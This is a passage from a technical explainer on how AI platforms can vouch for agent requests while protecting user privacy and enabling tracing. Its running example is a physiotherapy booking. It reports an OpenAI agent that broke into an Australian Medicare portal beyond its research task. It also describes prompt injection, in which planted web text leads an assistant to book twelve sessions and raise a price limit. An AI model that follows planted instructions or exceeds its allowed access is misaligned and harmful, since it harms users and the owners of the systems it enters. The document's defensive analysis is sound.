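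The researchers acknowledge that their security arguments are only sketches and that nobody has independently audited the circuit. They haven't tested chains of agents, such as the one from Dana's assistant through the booking agent to the clinic. Groth16 also needs a separate setup for each circuit, and a new kind of policy rule would need a new circuit. Anyone who kept the secret values from a circuit's setup could forge proofs.

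A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that an agent carries out the request as approved. The booking agent has to see the request to act on it, so it can first check the request against the hash. But Dana's platform can't tell from the proof whether the booking agent then reserved one session or twelve. The researchers suggest signed receipts for completed actions, or hardware that can report which program it ran, but they have built neither.

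## What can still identify the user

Even when Dana's platform leaves out her name, the booking company can still narrow down who she is from the other information it receives. The users who match all of that information form her anonymity set, which shrinks with each additional fact.

Suppose the platform has 1,000,000 users. The booking company serves only adults in one region who pay for the platform's premium tier, and the clinic gives a discount to members of a certain health plan. The platform therefore attests four facts about Dana:

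| Fact | Share of users | Users who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account | All | 1,000,000 |
| Is an adult | 80% | 800,000 |
| Lives in the region | 1 in 50 | 16,000 |
| Pays for the premium tier | 1 in 20 | 800 |
| Holds the health plan | 1 in 100 | 8 |

This calculation assumes that having one trait doesn't make a user more or less likely to have another, but real traits are often correlated. The platform has 10,000 plan members. If the insurer sells the plan only in Dana's region, those members make up half of the region's 20,000 users, and about 400 people remain instead of eight. If it sells the plan mainly elsewhere, Dana may be the only one left.

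The request narrows the set further, since probably only one of the eight people wants a physiotherapist after five this week. This doesn't give the booking company a name, but anyone with a second list may be able to find the name. The insurer, for example, knows which of its members live in the region. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's older finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

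The platform can protect Dana by attesting less and by sending each fact only to the company that needs it. The booking agent can find a slot without knowing about her health plan, so the platform can state the plan in a separate attestation for the clinic. The booking company can then narrow the request down to only 800 possible people instead of eight.

### Needless detail in the request

A language model usually writes the request, and it may add details from Dana's conversation that the booking doesn't need. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents pass work to one another. It used five models and 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, for a total of 4,979 runs. Each scenario included a file of private data, typically with 29 fields, of which the task needed three. When several agents worked together,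 their messages to one another leaked private data in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the final answers. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

The figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary booking, because half the scenarios included an attack. The paper also defines a leak inconsistently. In one place it exempts the fields a task needs, but elsewhere it treats every field in the file as unauthorized in messages between agents.

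In *The Interlocutor Effect*, the same researchers (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether models leak more private data when told that an AI agent rather than a person will read the answer. They gave four models the same data and privacy rules, and varied the described recipient and the answer format. In plain text, the models leaked data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was a person and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. In JSON, a structured format, the difference almost disappeared (82.6% for a person and 83.1% for an agent). The rates are this high because the scenarios were adversarial; in an ordinary test, the models leaked data in 12% of cases.

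The extra disclosure may not be mainly because the recipient is a machine. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the last two figures don't differ significantly. A similar test on Llama 3.3 didn't confirm the effect.

Agents that operate websites also disclose information through what they click. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (*SPILLage*, 2026) ran 1,080 shopping sessions on Amazon and eBay with two agent programs and three OpenAI models. Each prompt mixed details that mattered for the purchase with others that didn't, such as a divorce. With GPT-4o and one of the programs on Amazon, they counted 182 cases in which the agent typed an irrelevant detail and 905 in which it revealed one through its actions, such as choosing a filter. Some of these details were harmless, such as a preference for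 Bluetooth.

Telling an agent to be discreet does not reliably protect the user's privacy. When Roh and colleagues instructed an agent not to use irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, though they tested only 13 invented users. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases and found that they also collect more sensitive data than they need, and that instructions in the prompt prevent only a small part of this excess collection. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports a better result for a tool that checks whether a disclosure suits its context. The tool reduced leakage by more than 75% without harming the agents' work, but El Yagoubi and colleagues write that it performs worse in changing agent settings.

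It seems safer to remove the details before the agent starts. When Roh and colleagues did this, the share of completed tasks even rose, by up to 17.9 percentage points. Dana's platform could have one model read her conversation and fill in a form with fixed fields for the treatment, neighbourhood, day, hour and price. A second agent would see only the form and contact the booking company, so it couldn't pass on anything else about Dana.

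### Identifying a person from text

Most of these experiments count single details, but several harmless details can identify someone when a reader combines them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, lists inference across a session among the least-studied risks.

Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can do this with online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. It identified 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine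 correct, though they couldn't fully verify them.

Increasing the number of candidate accounts gave users only limited protection. In a test that matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, the method found 68.3% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, and about nine in ten of its matches were correct. The amount of shared information mattered more than the number of candidates. When the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them, they succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

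Lermen and colleagues caution that people who openly link their accounts are easier to identify than most. A forum history also contains far more text than a booking, so these results are little guide to the risk from a single request. They are more relevant to a per-service pseudonym. After a year, the booking company might have thirty requests under 7f3a9c, enough to work out Dana's neighbourhood, her working hours and where she takes her children to the dentist. Fresh random values in each attestation make such a profile much harder to build.

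### Location, language and other context

According to OpenAI's reference, ChatGPT can also send a service the user's language setting and a description of her software, along with the ids and the approximate location. The location can also include the region, country and time zone, and the reference doesn't specify how precise the location's coordinates are.

An uncommon language setting can identify someone almost as well as a rare health plan. If 1 in 200 of the 16,000 adults in Dana's region uses the assistant in Portuguese, that setting alone narrows the possible users to 80. If Dana asks for a physiotherapist and a dermatologist in the same chat, the conversation id lets the booking company link the two requests, even without a user id.

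A platform can omit most of this. OpenAI tells developers that their services must work without the location and software fields and must never base authorization on them. Dana's request already contains a neighbourhood, so her coordinates would add little to the search.

### Network address and timing

If Dana's assistant runs in the platform's data centre, the booking company doesn't see her own network address, but if it runs on her phone, the company does unless she uses a relay. Even with a relay, small differences in how software sets up encrypted connections can distinguish one client from another, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

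Encryption also doesn't hide which services an agent contacts. Roh and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeong and colleagues in which someone watching network traffic could infer the user's traits, such as health conditions and political orientation, from which sites the agent visited and when.

In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) found a similar leak in encrypted messages between agents. A classifier recognized the type of task about six times as often as chance, and did better than chance from the opening messages alone. It failed on workflows whose structure it hadn't seen in training. Dangol also found that 42% of the 1,424 agent services listed in a public registry are behind Cloudflare, and 75% are behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google. Each company can observe traffic to the services it hosts, but not the whole network.

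In Dana's case, such an observer could tell that someone on her platform was probably booking treatment, but would need more information to tell which of the users behind the same address she was. The accuracy of Dangol's classifier fell close to chance only with a full set of protections, covering both who communicates and the pattern of their messages, and these protections used extra bandwidth.

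Timing can also link the issuing of a token to its use if the token must be fetched in response to a fresh challenge. Dana's anonymity set at the issuer then includes only the clients that began fetching tokens between the challenge and the redemption. With ten new clients per second and a delay of two seconds, the set contains about twenty clients. Fetching tokens in advance avoids this.

### Keys that single out one user

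A dishonest issuer can recognize Dana's tokens if it gives her a key that no one else has. Christopher Wood also describes this attack in the IETF mailing-list thread *Dispatching draft on key consistency* (2022). If the issuer adds metadata to its tokens, it can track many people at once. Twenty yes-or-no marks have just over a million combinations, enough to give each user of Dana's platform a different one.

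A service can gather similar marks even when the issuers are honest. If it asks Dana's software for a token from each of many issuers, every success or failure reveals something about her. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise clients to limit the number of issuers and keys they use for each service.

Rescorla and Barnes warn that even if a system hides which attester vouched for a user, a service could find out by varying the list of attesters it accepts. Suppose the booking company normally accepts twenty, but shows Dana's software a list of ten. If her software succeeds, her attester is one of those ten. The company could keep halving the list and find her attester in at most five rounds, as long as it knew the same client was answering each time.

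To detect such tricks, clients need to confirm that they all see the same keys and lists. The IETF's *Key Consistency and Discovery* (2022) suggests that a trusted party could sign the correct key, that the issuer could prove the key is in a tamper-proof public log, or that users could compare keys among themselves. A shared proxy could also fetch the key for many users at once. The IETF's *draft-pw-privacypass-in-band-consistency* assigns the check to the attester, but warns that it is meaningless if an issuer may publish any number of keys, because each user could then get a different key from the official list. The latest version of *Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, Finkel and colleagues, 2023) has expired.

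These checks add little protection to an ordinary signed attestation, because the platform already knows who Dana is and could tell the booking company. But a platform can still expose its users by accident, for example by using a separate signing key for each corporate customer.

### A platform with few users

An ordinary attestation names the platform that signed it, so Dana's anonymity set can't be larger than that platform's customer base. If the platform had only 50,000 users, the same four facts would match an average of 0.4 people, and Dana would probably be the only user who fitted. The name of a specialised platform reveals even more. For example, if the signer is an assistant for people with multiple sclerosis, its name alone suggests that Dana probably has the disease.

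Systems that hide the attester can help, because the anonymity set then includes the customers of every platform that might have vouched. Twenty platforms with 50,000 users each would bring Dana back to a set of about eight, assuming nobody has accounts on several of them. An ordinary signature can't hide the attester, because the booking agent has to check it with a specific platform's key. Small platforms could instead have a larger company sign on their behalf, but they would then have to trust it with their requests.

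### When the task requires a name

Some tasks can't be anonymous to everyone involved. A courier needs an address, an airline needs the passenger's name, and a clinic needs to know who it is treating. El Yagoubi and colleagues include the patient's name among the few details that a scheduling agent needs.

Vouching can still limit who learns the name, and when. Dana can give her name at the front desk. If the clinic wants it earlier, the platform can encrypt it with the clinic's public key once the booking agent has chosen that clinic. The booking agent passes on the encrypted name but can't read it. A shop could send a parcel under a delivery code that only the courier can match to an address, or Dana could collect it from a locker and give no address.

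The user's identity stays hidden only while the booking company and the clinic keep their records separate. Both store the booking number, so they could use it to link her name to the request and to any pseudonym the booking company has for her.

Even a clinic that knows Dana's name can use the attestation to verify what she approved without receiving her account number or her conversation with the assistant.

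## What the downstream agent must take on trust

When the booking agent accepts Dana's attestation, it relies on at least seven separate claims. The phrase "this request is authorized" covers all of them, but the platform's signature proves little about most and nothing about some.

| Claim | What the signature proves | What the booking agent can check alone | What rests on the platform's word |
|---|---|---|---|
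| A real person holds the account | The platform called the account verified | Nothing at the time, though missed appointments show up later | How it verified the account, and who was typing |
| She has the right to ask | The platform listed a permitted action and a valid payment method | Whether a deposit arrives, if the company asks for one | That the card is hers, and that she may book for anyone else involved |
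| She asked for this booking | The platform attributed the request to one of its users | Nothing | That she approved it and saw what she was approving |
| The assistant passed her request on unaltered | Nobody has changed the request since the platform signed it | The hash | That the signed request matched what she asked for |
| The platform enforces limits on each user | At most, that the platform claims to | Repeated pseudonyms, or repeated tags from an anonymous credential | That one person can't open many accounts |
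| The signing key is safe | Nothing, because a thief's signatures verify too | Whether the platform still publishes the key, and whether requests suddenly multiply | How it guards the key and how soon it would notice a theft |
| The platform will help if something goes wrong | At most, that it signed a trace reference | Its contract and its past conduct | That it kept the record and will use it |

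Two platforms can both write `verified_account` when one has checked a passport and the other has only emailed a link. The booking company can ask each platform to publish what it means by the term, so that it at least has a specific definition to cite in a later complaint. Even a careful check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account now, so a thief who logs in with Dana's password gets the same attestation she would.

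Whether a user has the right to make a request often depends on someone outside the platform. Dana may have told her assistant to book physiotherapy whenever her knee hurts, but that doesn't show that she is entitled to charge this session to her employer's health plan. The insurer decides that, and the platform can only pass on what the insurer has told it.

As for limits, Cloudflare relies on each platform's concern for its reputation, which weakens if the credential hides which platform vouched.

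### A valid signature on a request Dana never made

Banks and login providers also risk having keys and passwords stolen. AI platforms have a further problem because a language model prepares the request, and the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text.

To find a clinic, Dana's assistant may read web pages, reviews or her email. Someone who can put text in one of those places can include instructions for the assistant, which is called prompt injection. If the assistant follows them, it might request twelve sessions at a clinic Dana has never heard of. The request comes from her logged-in account in the usual format, so the platform's signing service signs it.

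All the booking agent's checks then succeed. The hash matches because the platform computed it after the assistant had gone wrong. Nobody stole a key, and the platform's attestation matches its own records, which show a request from Dana. Replacing the key wouldn't help, because the platform would sign the same assistant's next request with the new one.

The price limit may not help either. If the assistant fills in `max_price_eur` itself, the text that added eleven sessions can also raise the limit. The limit protects Dana only if the signing service takes it from something she entered or confirmed.

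Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* relates its work to this problem. The paper's zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't prevent the mistake, though, because they don't show why the agent made the request.

#### How often this happens

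OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists malicious instructions hidden in a website as one way an assistant can be led to pursue the wrong goal. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) measures the problem in a simulation. It proposes a set of security checks for agents that work across organizations, and tests 14 kinds of attack with the checks off and on. In one attack, notes that an agent had to read contained a hidden instruction. The paper tests five wordings of the instruction on five models, three times each. The attack failed in 51% of trials without checks, and in 52% with checks on the agent's identity, certificate, software and tool use. Across the 11 kinds of attack tested in every configuration, the same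 checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 40% to 80%.

The figure of about one half is weak evidence about the assistant Dana would use today. The five models tested were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and their results varied widely. Two never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it in 93% of trials. A panel of five models judged the results, and four of them were also among the models tested. But the lack of any improvement probably does apply to better models, because a misled agent still has a genuine key, a genuine certificate and approved software.

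Nguyen and Husain's software checks stop some related attacks. In their simulation, the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% when someone secretly replaced the agent's model, and from 27% to 100% when someone altered its standing instructions. They also released a package that lets a receiving company demand a signed report of which model, tools and instructions the caller is running, but their results come from the simulation, not from the package. The report comes from the caller's own computer, so an attacker who controls that computer can falsify it.

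### Confirmation, device signatures and narrow scopes

The platform can ask Dana to approve the request before it signs. Her phone would show one session, Tuesday at 17:30, up to 70 euros, and the platform would sign only after she tapped a button. If the summary showed twelve sessions instead, she would notice. But ordinary code has to write this summary from the exact request the platform is about to sign, because a misled assistant could describe one session and request twelve. Dana also won't notice a planted recommendation if the clinic looks as good as any other.

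OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may lead them to approve everything out of habit. It also wants models to ask before taking a potentially costly action when the source of an instruction is unclear, but a model that has mistaken planted text for Dana's instructions may treat the source as clear and not ask.

The booking agent can't see Dana tap the button, so it would also have to take the platform's word for a field such as `user_confirmed`. Her phone could provide better evidence by signing the request with a private key that is kept in protected hardware and works only after she uses her fingerprint. A misled assistant on the platform's servers couldn't produce that signature.

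To check the phone's signature, the booking agent needs the phone's public key, and a permanent key would identify Dana as reliably as an account number. The phone could use a new key for each booking, and the platform could certify the key without naming her. But a dishonest platform could generate a key itself and certify that it belongs to a phone. Ruling this out would require the phone's manufacturer to vouch for the hardware, and the booking agent would then have to trust the manufacturer. The platform probably also wrote the app that shows Dana what she is signing. A device signature therefore protects the booking agent much better against a misled assistant than against a dishonest platform.

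A narrow scope limits the damage when the assistant goes wrong. OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree on a scope for each task, and the platform to record it in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. The assistant must also stop at a set time unless someone confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to agree before it books anything. The user then doesn't have to approve every taxi, but a misled assistant could spend up to $4,000.

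Dana's scope could be one session at up to 70 euros. If code in the signing service enforces that limit, the assistant can't get a signature for twelve sessions, whatever it has read, but it can still get one for a session at the wrong clinic.

Nguyen and Husain's results suggest that such rules help but leave gaps. A rule against processing the same transaction twice raised the share of repeats stopped from 15% to 75%. The rule checked for a transaction number in the agent's output, and some models left the number out.

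### No more authority than the platform holds

Dana can approve a charge to her own card, and the platform can vouch that she did. But neither Dana nor the platform can give her permission to read another patient's file, so the clinic should refuse a request for that file even if the platform's signature on it is valid.

The booking company therefore needs a list of the claims it accepts from each platform, as well as a list of accepted platforms. It might trust an assistant's platform about payment methods but check a medical register to find out whether someone is a doctor. Without the list of claims, one careless platform or one misled assistant could get the booking agent to do anything it is able to do.

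Nguyen and Husain enforce a similar rule for certificates, which organizations sign to vouch for their agents. An organization may vouch only for its own agents. When one organization tried to vouch for another's agent, the attack failed in every trial with the rule. Without the rule, it still failed in 75% of trials because the models happened to refuse.

A signature doesn't verify the claims in a request. If Dana's request includes the sentence "the clinic's manager has agreed to a free session", the platform's signature shows only that the request contained that sentence. The clinic would have to confirm that its manager agreed.

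### When the booking agent vouches to the clinic

Suppose the booking company signs its own statement for the clinic's agent. The company knows that it received an attestation from a platform it accepts and that the attestation passed its checks, but it doesn't know whether Dana exists. If it writes that a verified customer wants the appointment, it turns the platform's claim into its own, and the clinic can't tell that the booking company didn't verify the customer itself. A more accurate statement would name the platform, repeat its claim, and say when the booking agent checked the attestation.

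The clinic now has to trust the platform for everything in the table, and trust the booking company to have done its checks and chosen its platforms well. The booking agent also reads text from many clinics, so someone can mislead it in the same way they can mislead Dana's assistant.

Each company along the way may tighten the limits but should never loosen them. For example, the booking agent may lower a limit of 70 euros to 55, but should not raise it to 85. The clinic can verify that the limit wasn't raised if it also receives the platform's original attestation, though that reveals Dana's original limit.

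OpenAI requires an assistant that delegates work to ensure that its sub-agents and any third parties keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. Dana's assistant can't enforce this at a clinic that runs another company's software. It can put the limits in the attestation, but if Dana changes her mind after the clinic has accepted, the cancellation has to go through the booking company.

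Nguyen and Husain's simulation does not establish how well checks work over several such steps. The simulated organizations all ran inside one program, with a single checkpoint that had access to each request's origin. It checked the requester's key and certificate only once, on entry. When one organization's agent then contacted another's, the only entry check was whether the second organization had cut off the first.

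They also let outside requests read an organization's records but never change them. This raised the share of unauthorized changes stopped from 16% to 71%, but it would also block Dana's booking, which changes the clinic's calendar. A clinic that accepts bookings from other companies' agents has to allow some outside changes, and it needs something like an attestation to decide which ones.

### What developers tell models about relayed approvals

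The downstream agents may themselves be language models. Even after ordinary code has checked the signature, a model may have to decide how to interpret a message that Dana has approved something.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals: Anthropic, the operators who build services on Claude, and the users of those services. Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from agents that aren't its principals, and it should treat any instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information. When one Claude model directs several others, it acts as their operator or user and treats what they send back as information.

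If the clinic's agent runs on Claude, the clinic is its operator. The booking agent may count as a user, because Anthropic assigns these roles by a party's position in the conversation, whether or not the party is human. Otherwise it is an outside agent. In either case, under Anthropic's rules, its message that Dana has approved twelve sessions is a report of an approval, which the clinic's agent should weigh against the attestation and the clinic's own instructions.

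Anthropic also lets an operator give its users no more trust than the operator itself has. If a message in the user's part of the conversation claims to come from the operator and nothing confirms this, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust. It can be less wary if the message asks for more caution. The same distinction suits relayed approvals. The clinic's agent can safely act on "ask her before you charge the card", but not on "she has waived the price limit".

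OpenAI gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless an authoritative instruction delegates some to them. A clinic that builds its agent on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to treat a verified attestation from a listed platform as approval for one booking up to the stated price. Even then, the model should question what it receives. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should check with the user before it does anything.

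The booking agent can't check with Dana directly because it doesn't know who she is. It would have to send its question to the platform. The platform's ordinary code should then ask her, since the assistant may be the part that went wrong.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities, not delegation.

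Both companies describe behaviour that they are trying to train, so a booking company shouldn't leave its checks to the model. Nguyen and Husain ran their checks in ordinary code, which took about 174 microseconds per request. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks as without them (92% and 91%). The code also has to report its result to the model in a place where the sender can't write. Otherwise a dishonest sender could add a line to the request stating that the attestation is valid.

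### When to accept a request

Since the booking agent can't verify most of the claims, it has to decide how much risk it will accept. The following rule is an illustration with invented amounts. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is bad for any reason, $g$ the gain from a good request, $L$ the loss from a bad one, and $C$ the amount of that loss that the company can expect to recover from the platform. The company should accept when

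$$g(1-p) > p(L-C)$$

Suppose a good request earns the company 5 dollars and a bad one costs it 200.

| Chance of a bad request | Recovered | Expected gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 dollars | 4.95 dollars | 2.00 dollars | Accept |
| 3% | 0 dollars | 4.85 dollars | 6.00 dollars | Refuse |
| 3% | 100 dollars | 4.85 dollars | 3.00 dollars | Accept |

The company breaks even at a risk of $p = g/(g+L-C)$, which is about 2.4% with no recovery and 4.8% if it can recover 100 dollars. At a risk of 3%, it comes out ahead if it can recover a little over 38 dollars. A narrow scope also raises the break-even risk. If a limit of one session reduces the loss from 200 dollars to 70, the company can accept requests up to a risk of about 6.7% without recovering anything.

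Each additional company in the chain raises the risk. If each one independently introduces a 1% chance of a bad request, the total is 1.99% for two companies and 2.97% for three. With no recovery, a receiver with these gains and losses should accept a request that two companies have handled and refuse one that three have handled.

The company has to estimate $p$ from experience, which takes many bookings. If 3% of a platform's requests are bad, the first hundred will still include at most one bad request about one time in five, and the company could easily conclude that the rate is 1%.

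A good record can also mislead because failures may come all at once. If someone steals a key, or many assistants read the same planted text, hundreds of bad requests could arrive in one afternoon from a platform that had caused no trouble for a year. The company can limit its losses by capping each platform's open bookings. With a cap of 50, it could lose at most 10,000 dollars before it noticed.

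## Tracing a harmful request to a person

Suppose forty patients miss appointments at the clinic in one week, all booked from Dana's platform through the booking company. The clinic has the booking numbers, the booking company has the attestations, and only the platform can match the attestations to accounts. The three companies can combine these records to find out who was responsible, and the platform need not share the name.

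### Following the trace reference

The complaint travels back along the route that the bookings took, much as phone companies trace a nuisance call from one network to the previous one:

1. The clinic sends the booking company the forty booking numbers and its record that nobody attended.
2. The booking company finds the attestation it stored with each booking. It sends the attestations to the platform, with the original requests and the clinic's complaint.
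3. The platform verifies its own signature on each attestation. This stops a company from complaining about requests that the platform never vouched for.
4. The platform looks up the trace references. All forty may lead to one account, or to forty accounts that share a payment card.
5. It examines its other records to see whether the user approved the bookings, whether someone had taken over the account, and whether planted text misled the assistant.
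6. It warns, charges or suspends the user and tells the booking company that it has dealt with the complaint. It gives the name only to someone with a legal right to it, such as a court.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. This procedure provides a form of both without revealing the user's name to every receiver.

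The platform's answer to a complaint can still reveal that two bookings came from the same user. If the booking company complains about one booking from March and another from June, and the platform replies that it has suspended the user behind both, the company learns that one person made them. A dishonest company could file complaints just to link its customers' bookings. The platform should therefore answer each complaint separately and look into companies that complain unusually often.

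#### What to log, and for how long

Each company has to keep its part of the evidence:

| Company | Record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Booking number and attendance | To show what went wrong |
| Booking company | Booking number and signed attestation | To show which platform vouched for the booking |
| Booking company | The exact request | To recompute the hash in the attestation |
| Booking company | The platform's public key at the time | To verify the signature after the platform changes its key |
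| Platform | Trace reference and account | To find the user |
| Platform | What the user saw and approved | To tell the user's request from the assistant's mistake |
| Platform | Logins to the account | To detect a thief |
| Platform | What the assistant read beforehand | To find planted instructions |

The platform should store its record before it releases the attestation. If it releases the attestation first and then crashes, the booking company may hold a valid attestation whose trace reference matches no record.

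How long the platform should keep its records depends on how late a complaint can arrive. Suppose the clinic takes bookings up to 60 days ahead and complains within 30 days of a missed appointment, and the booking company forwards the complaint within 14 days. The platform might not hear of a problem until 104 days after it signed. If it deletes its records after 90 days, it can't trace some of the bookings, even if the other two companies still have their records. A limit of 120 days would cover them all. When a complaint arrives, the platform can set aside the records it concerns and delete the rest on schedule.

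The record of what the assistant read is also the most sensitive, since it may include Dana's email. The platform could delete it sooner, but that would make it harder to tell whether a booking came from Dana or from a planted instruction.

If the attestation contains a per-service pseudonym, the platform can find the account even without a log. It computes the pseudonym for each of its million accounts, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds, and looks for the match. The match identifies the account but doesn't show what its owner approved.

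#### How a trace fails

The platform may refuse to help because it finds the complaint weak or doesn't want to lose a customer. The booking company can still prove that the platform vouched for the request, but the signature contains no name.

If the platform is in another country, an order from the clinic's local court may have no force there. The court may have to ask that country's authorities for help, and the platform's records may expire while it waits. The clinic should therefore ask the platform to preserve the records before starting legal proceedings.

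The trace may also lead to the wrong person, because it ends at an account, and a thief or a relative who shares Dana's phone may have typed the request. The attestation gives her some protection, because the booking company can't blame her for twelve sessions if it holds an attestation for only one. But it doesn't protect her against an error by the platform, which writes both the attestation and the log. A signature made by her own phone would give her independent evidence. Without one, the platform should at least hear her side before it charges her and, where the law allows, tell her before it gives anyone her name.

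### The Medicare portal

A trace usually starts when a receiver notices harm, but sometimes only the platform can see it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident involved no vouching scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was running the agent itself during internal training and evaluation. Still, the government learned who was behind the intrusion only because OpenAI found it in its own records and reported it.

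Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

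Information Age reports that the break-in happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives 18 June, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. The dates are consistent, because it was still 18 June in California and in UTC.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's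 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would probably have found nothing in August. A rule requiring agents to sign their requests might not have helped. An agent trying to get around a website's controls can leave out its signature, and a signature in the server's log helps only once someone reads the log.

The delay was possible partly because no rule required OpenAI to report sooner. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The government now plans such a law. The review it commissioned recommended fixed deadlines for these reports, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni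 penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

### How universities answer for unnamed readers

Universities already have rules for reporting incidents to one another and to the services their members use. They need these rules because they routinely vouch for people without naming them. For example, when a university buys access to a publisher's journals, its students and staff can read them without necessarily giving the publisher their names. When a student opens an article, the publisher's website sends her to the university's login page. The university checks her password and sends the publisher a signed statement about her.

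REFEDS's *Pseudonymous Access Entity Category* (2023) sets out what such a statement should contain. REFEDS coordinates the work of identity federations, groups of universities and services that accept one another's logins. The statement names the university, gives the student a different pseudonym for each service, and describes her affiliation, such as student or staff, and how carefully the university checks identities. To receive these details, a service has to show that it needs them and promise not to use them for other purposes.

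SAFIRE's *pairwise id* explains that the South African federation can make the pseudonym by hashing the student's identifier together with the service's, then adding the university's name after an @ sign. SAFIRE doesn't mention using a secret key. Without one, a publisher could test guesses at a student's identifier.

Suppose a student's account downloads ten thousand articles overnight. The publisher doesn't need her name to respond. It can block the pseudonym, but it can't tell whether the student did this herself or a thief has her password, so it reports the pseudonym and the times to the university. The university finds the account, speaks to the student or resets her password, and tells the publisher that it has dealt with the problem.

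The arrangement works only if the university answers. GÉANT's *Why Sirtfi* describes organisations that blocked logins from elsewhere, or opted out of eduGAIN, a service that links national federations, because they didn't trust the other members. *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi) Version 2* (2022) is meant to supply that trust. An organisation that joins declares, among other things, that it:

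- can promptly suspend a user's access and can contact its users
- keeps records with accurate times and identifiers for use in investigations
- provides a security contact and responds to other members' requests for help
- notifies other members when an investigation suggests that an incident involves them.

The last duty is new in version 2. Under rules like these, OpenAI would have had a security contact to write to at Services Australia and a duty to tell the agency, although Sirtfi sets no deadline for doing so. The rules require a university to respect users' privacy in line with its own policies or legal advice, and they don't require it to reveal a user's name.

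Sirtfi also relies on organisations to assess their own compliance, and it doesn't require an audit. It leaves the retention period to each organisation's own policy, so two universities can both comply even if one deletes its records much sooner.

The same rules cover services that stand in front of other services, as the booking company does with the clinic. REFEDS's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises the operator of such a service to ensure that the services behind it also keep the necessary logs. By the same reasoning, the booking company should require clinics to keep booking numbers for as long as it keeps attestations.

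AI platforms would find it harder to give similar assurances. A university enrols students under their real names and can discipline them, and a suspended student can't easily enrol somewhere else the next day. A platform may know only a user's email address and payment card. University statements also contain little information about authorization. REFEDS warns that services that base access on details such as affiliation will inevitably turn away some people who are entitled to it and admit others who aren't. An attestation for Dana avoids this problem by recording what she approved.

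### Signatures that an appointed party can open

Universities and platforms can trace a user only if they can connect what they signed to an account. A platform can't do this if it lets Dana's phone use blinded tokens or anonymous credentials. Identity escrow can still make her traceable by attaching her encrypted identity to each request.

A group signature does this. It shows that a member of a group signed a message, but not which member. Each member has a different private key, but a single public key can be used to verify all their signatures. The group could be the platform's verified users, with Dana's phone signing her booking request. The booking agent could check that a verified user had signed, but couldn't link the request to her other bookings. An appointed party, called the opener, has a key that reveals which member signed.

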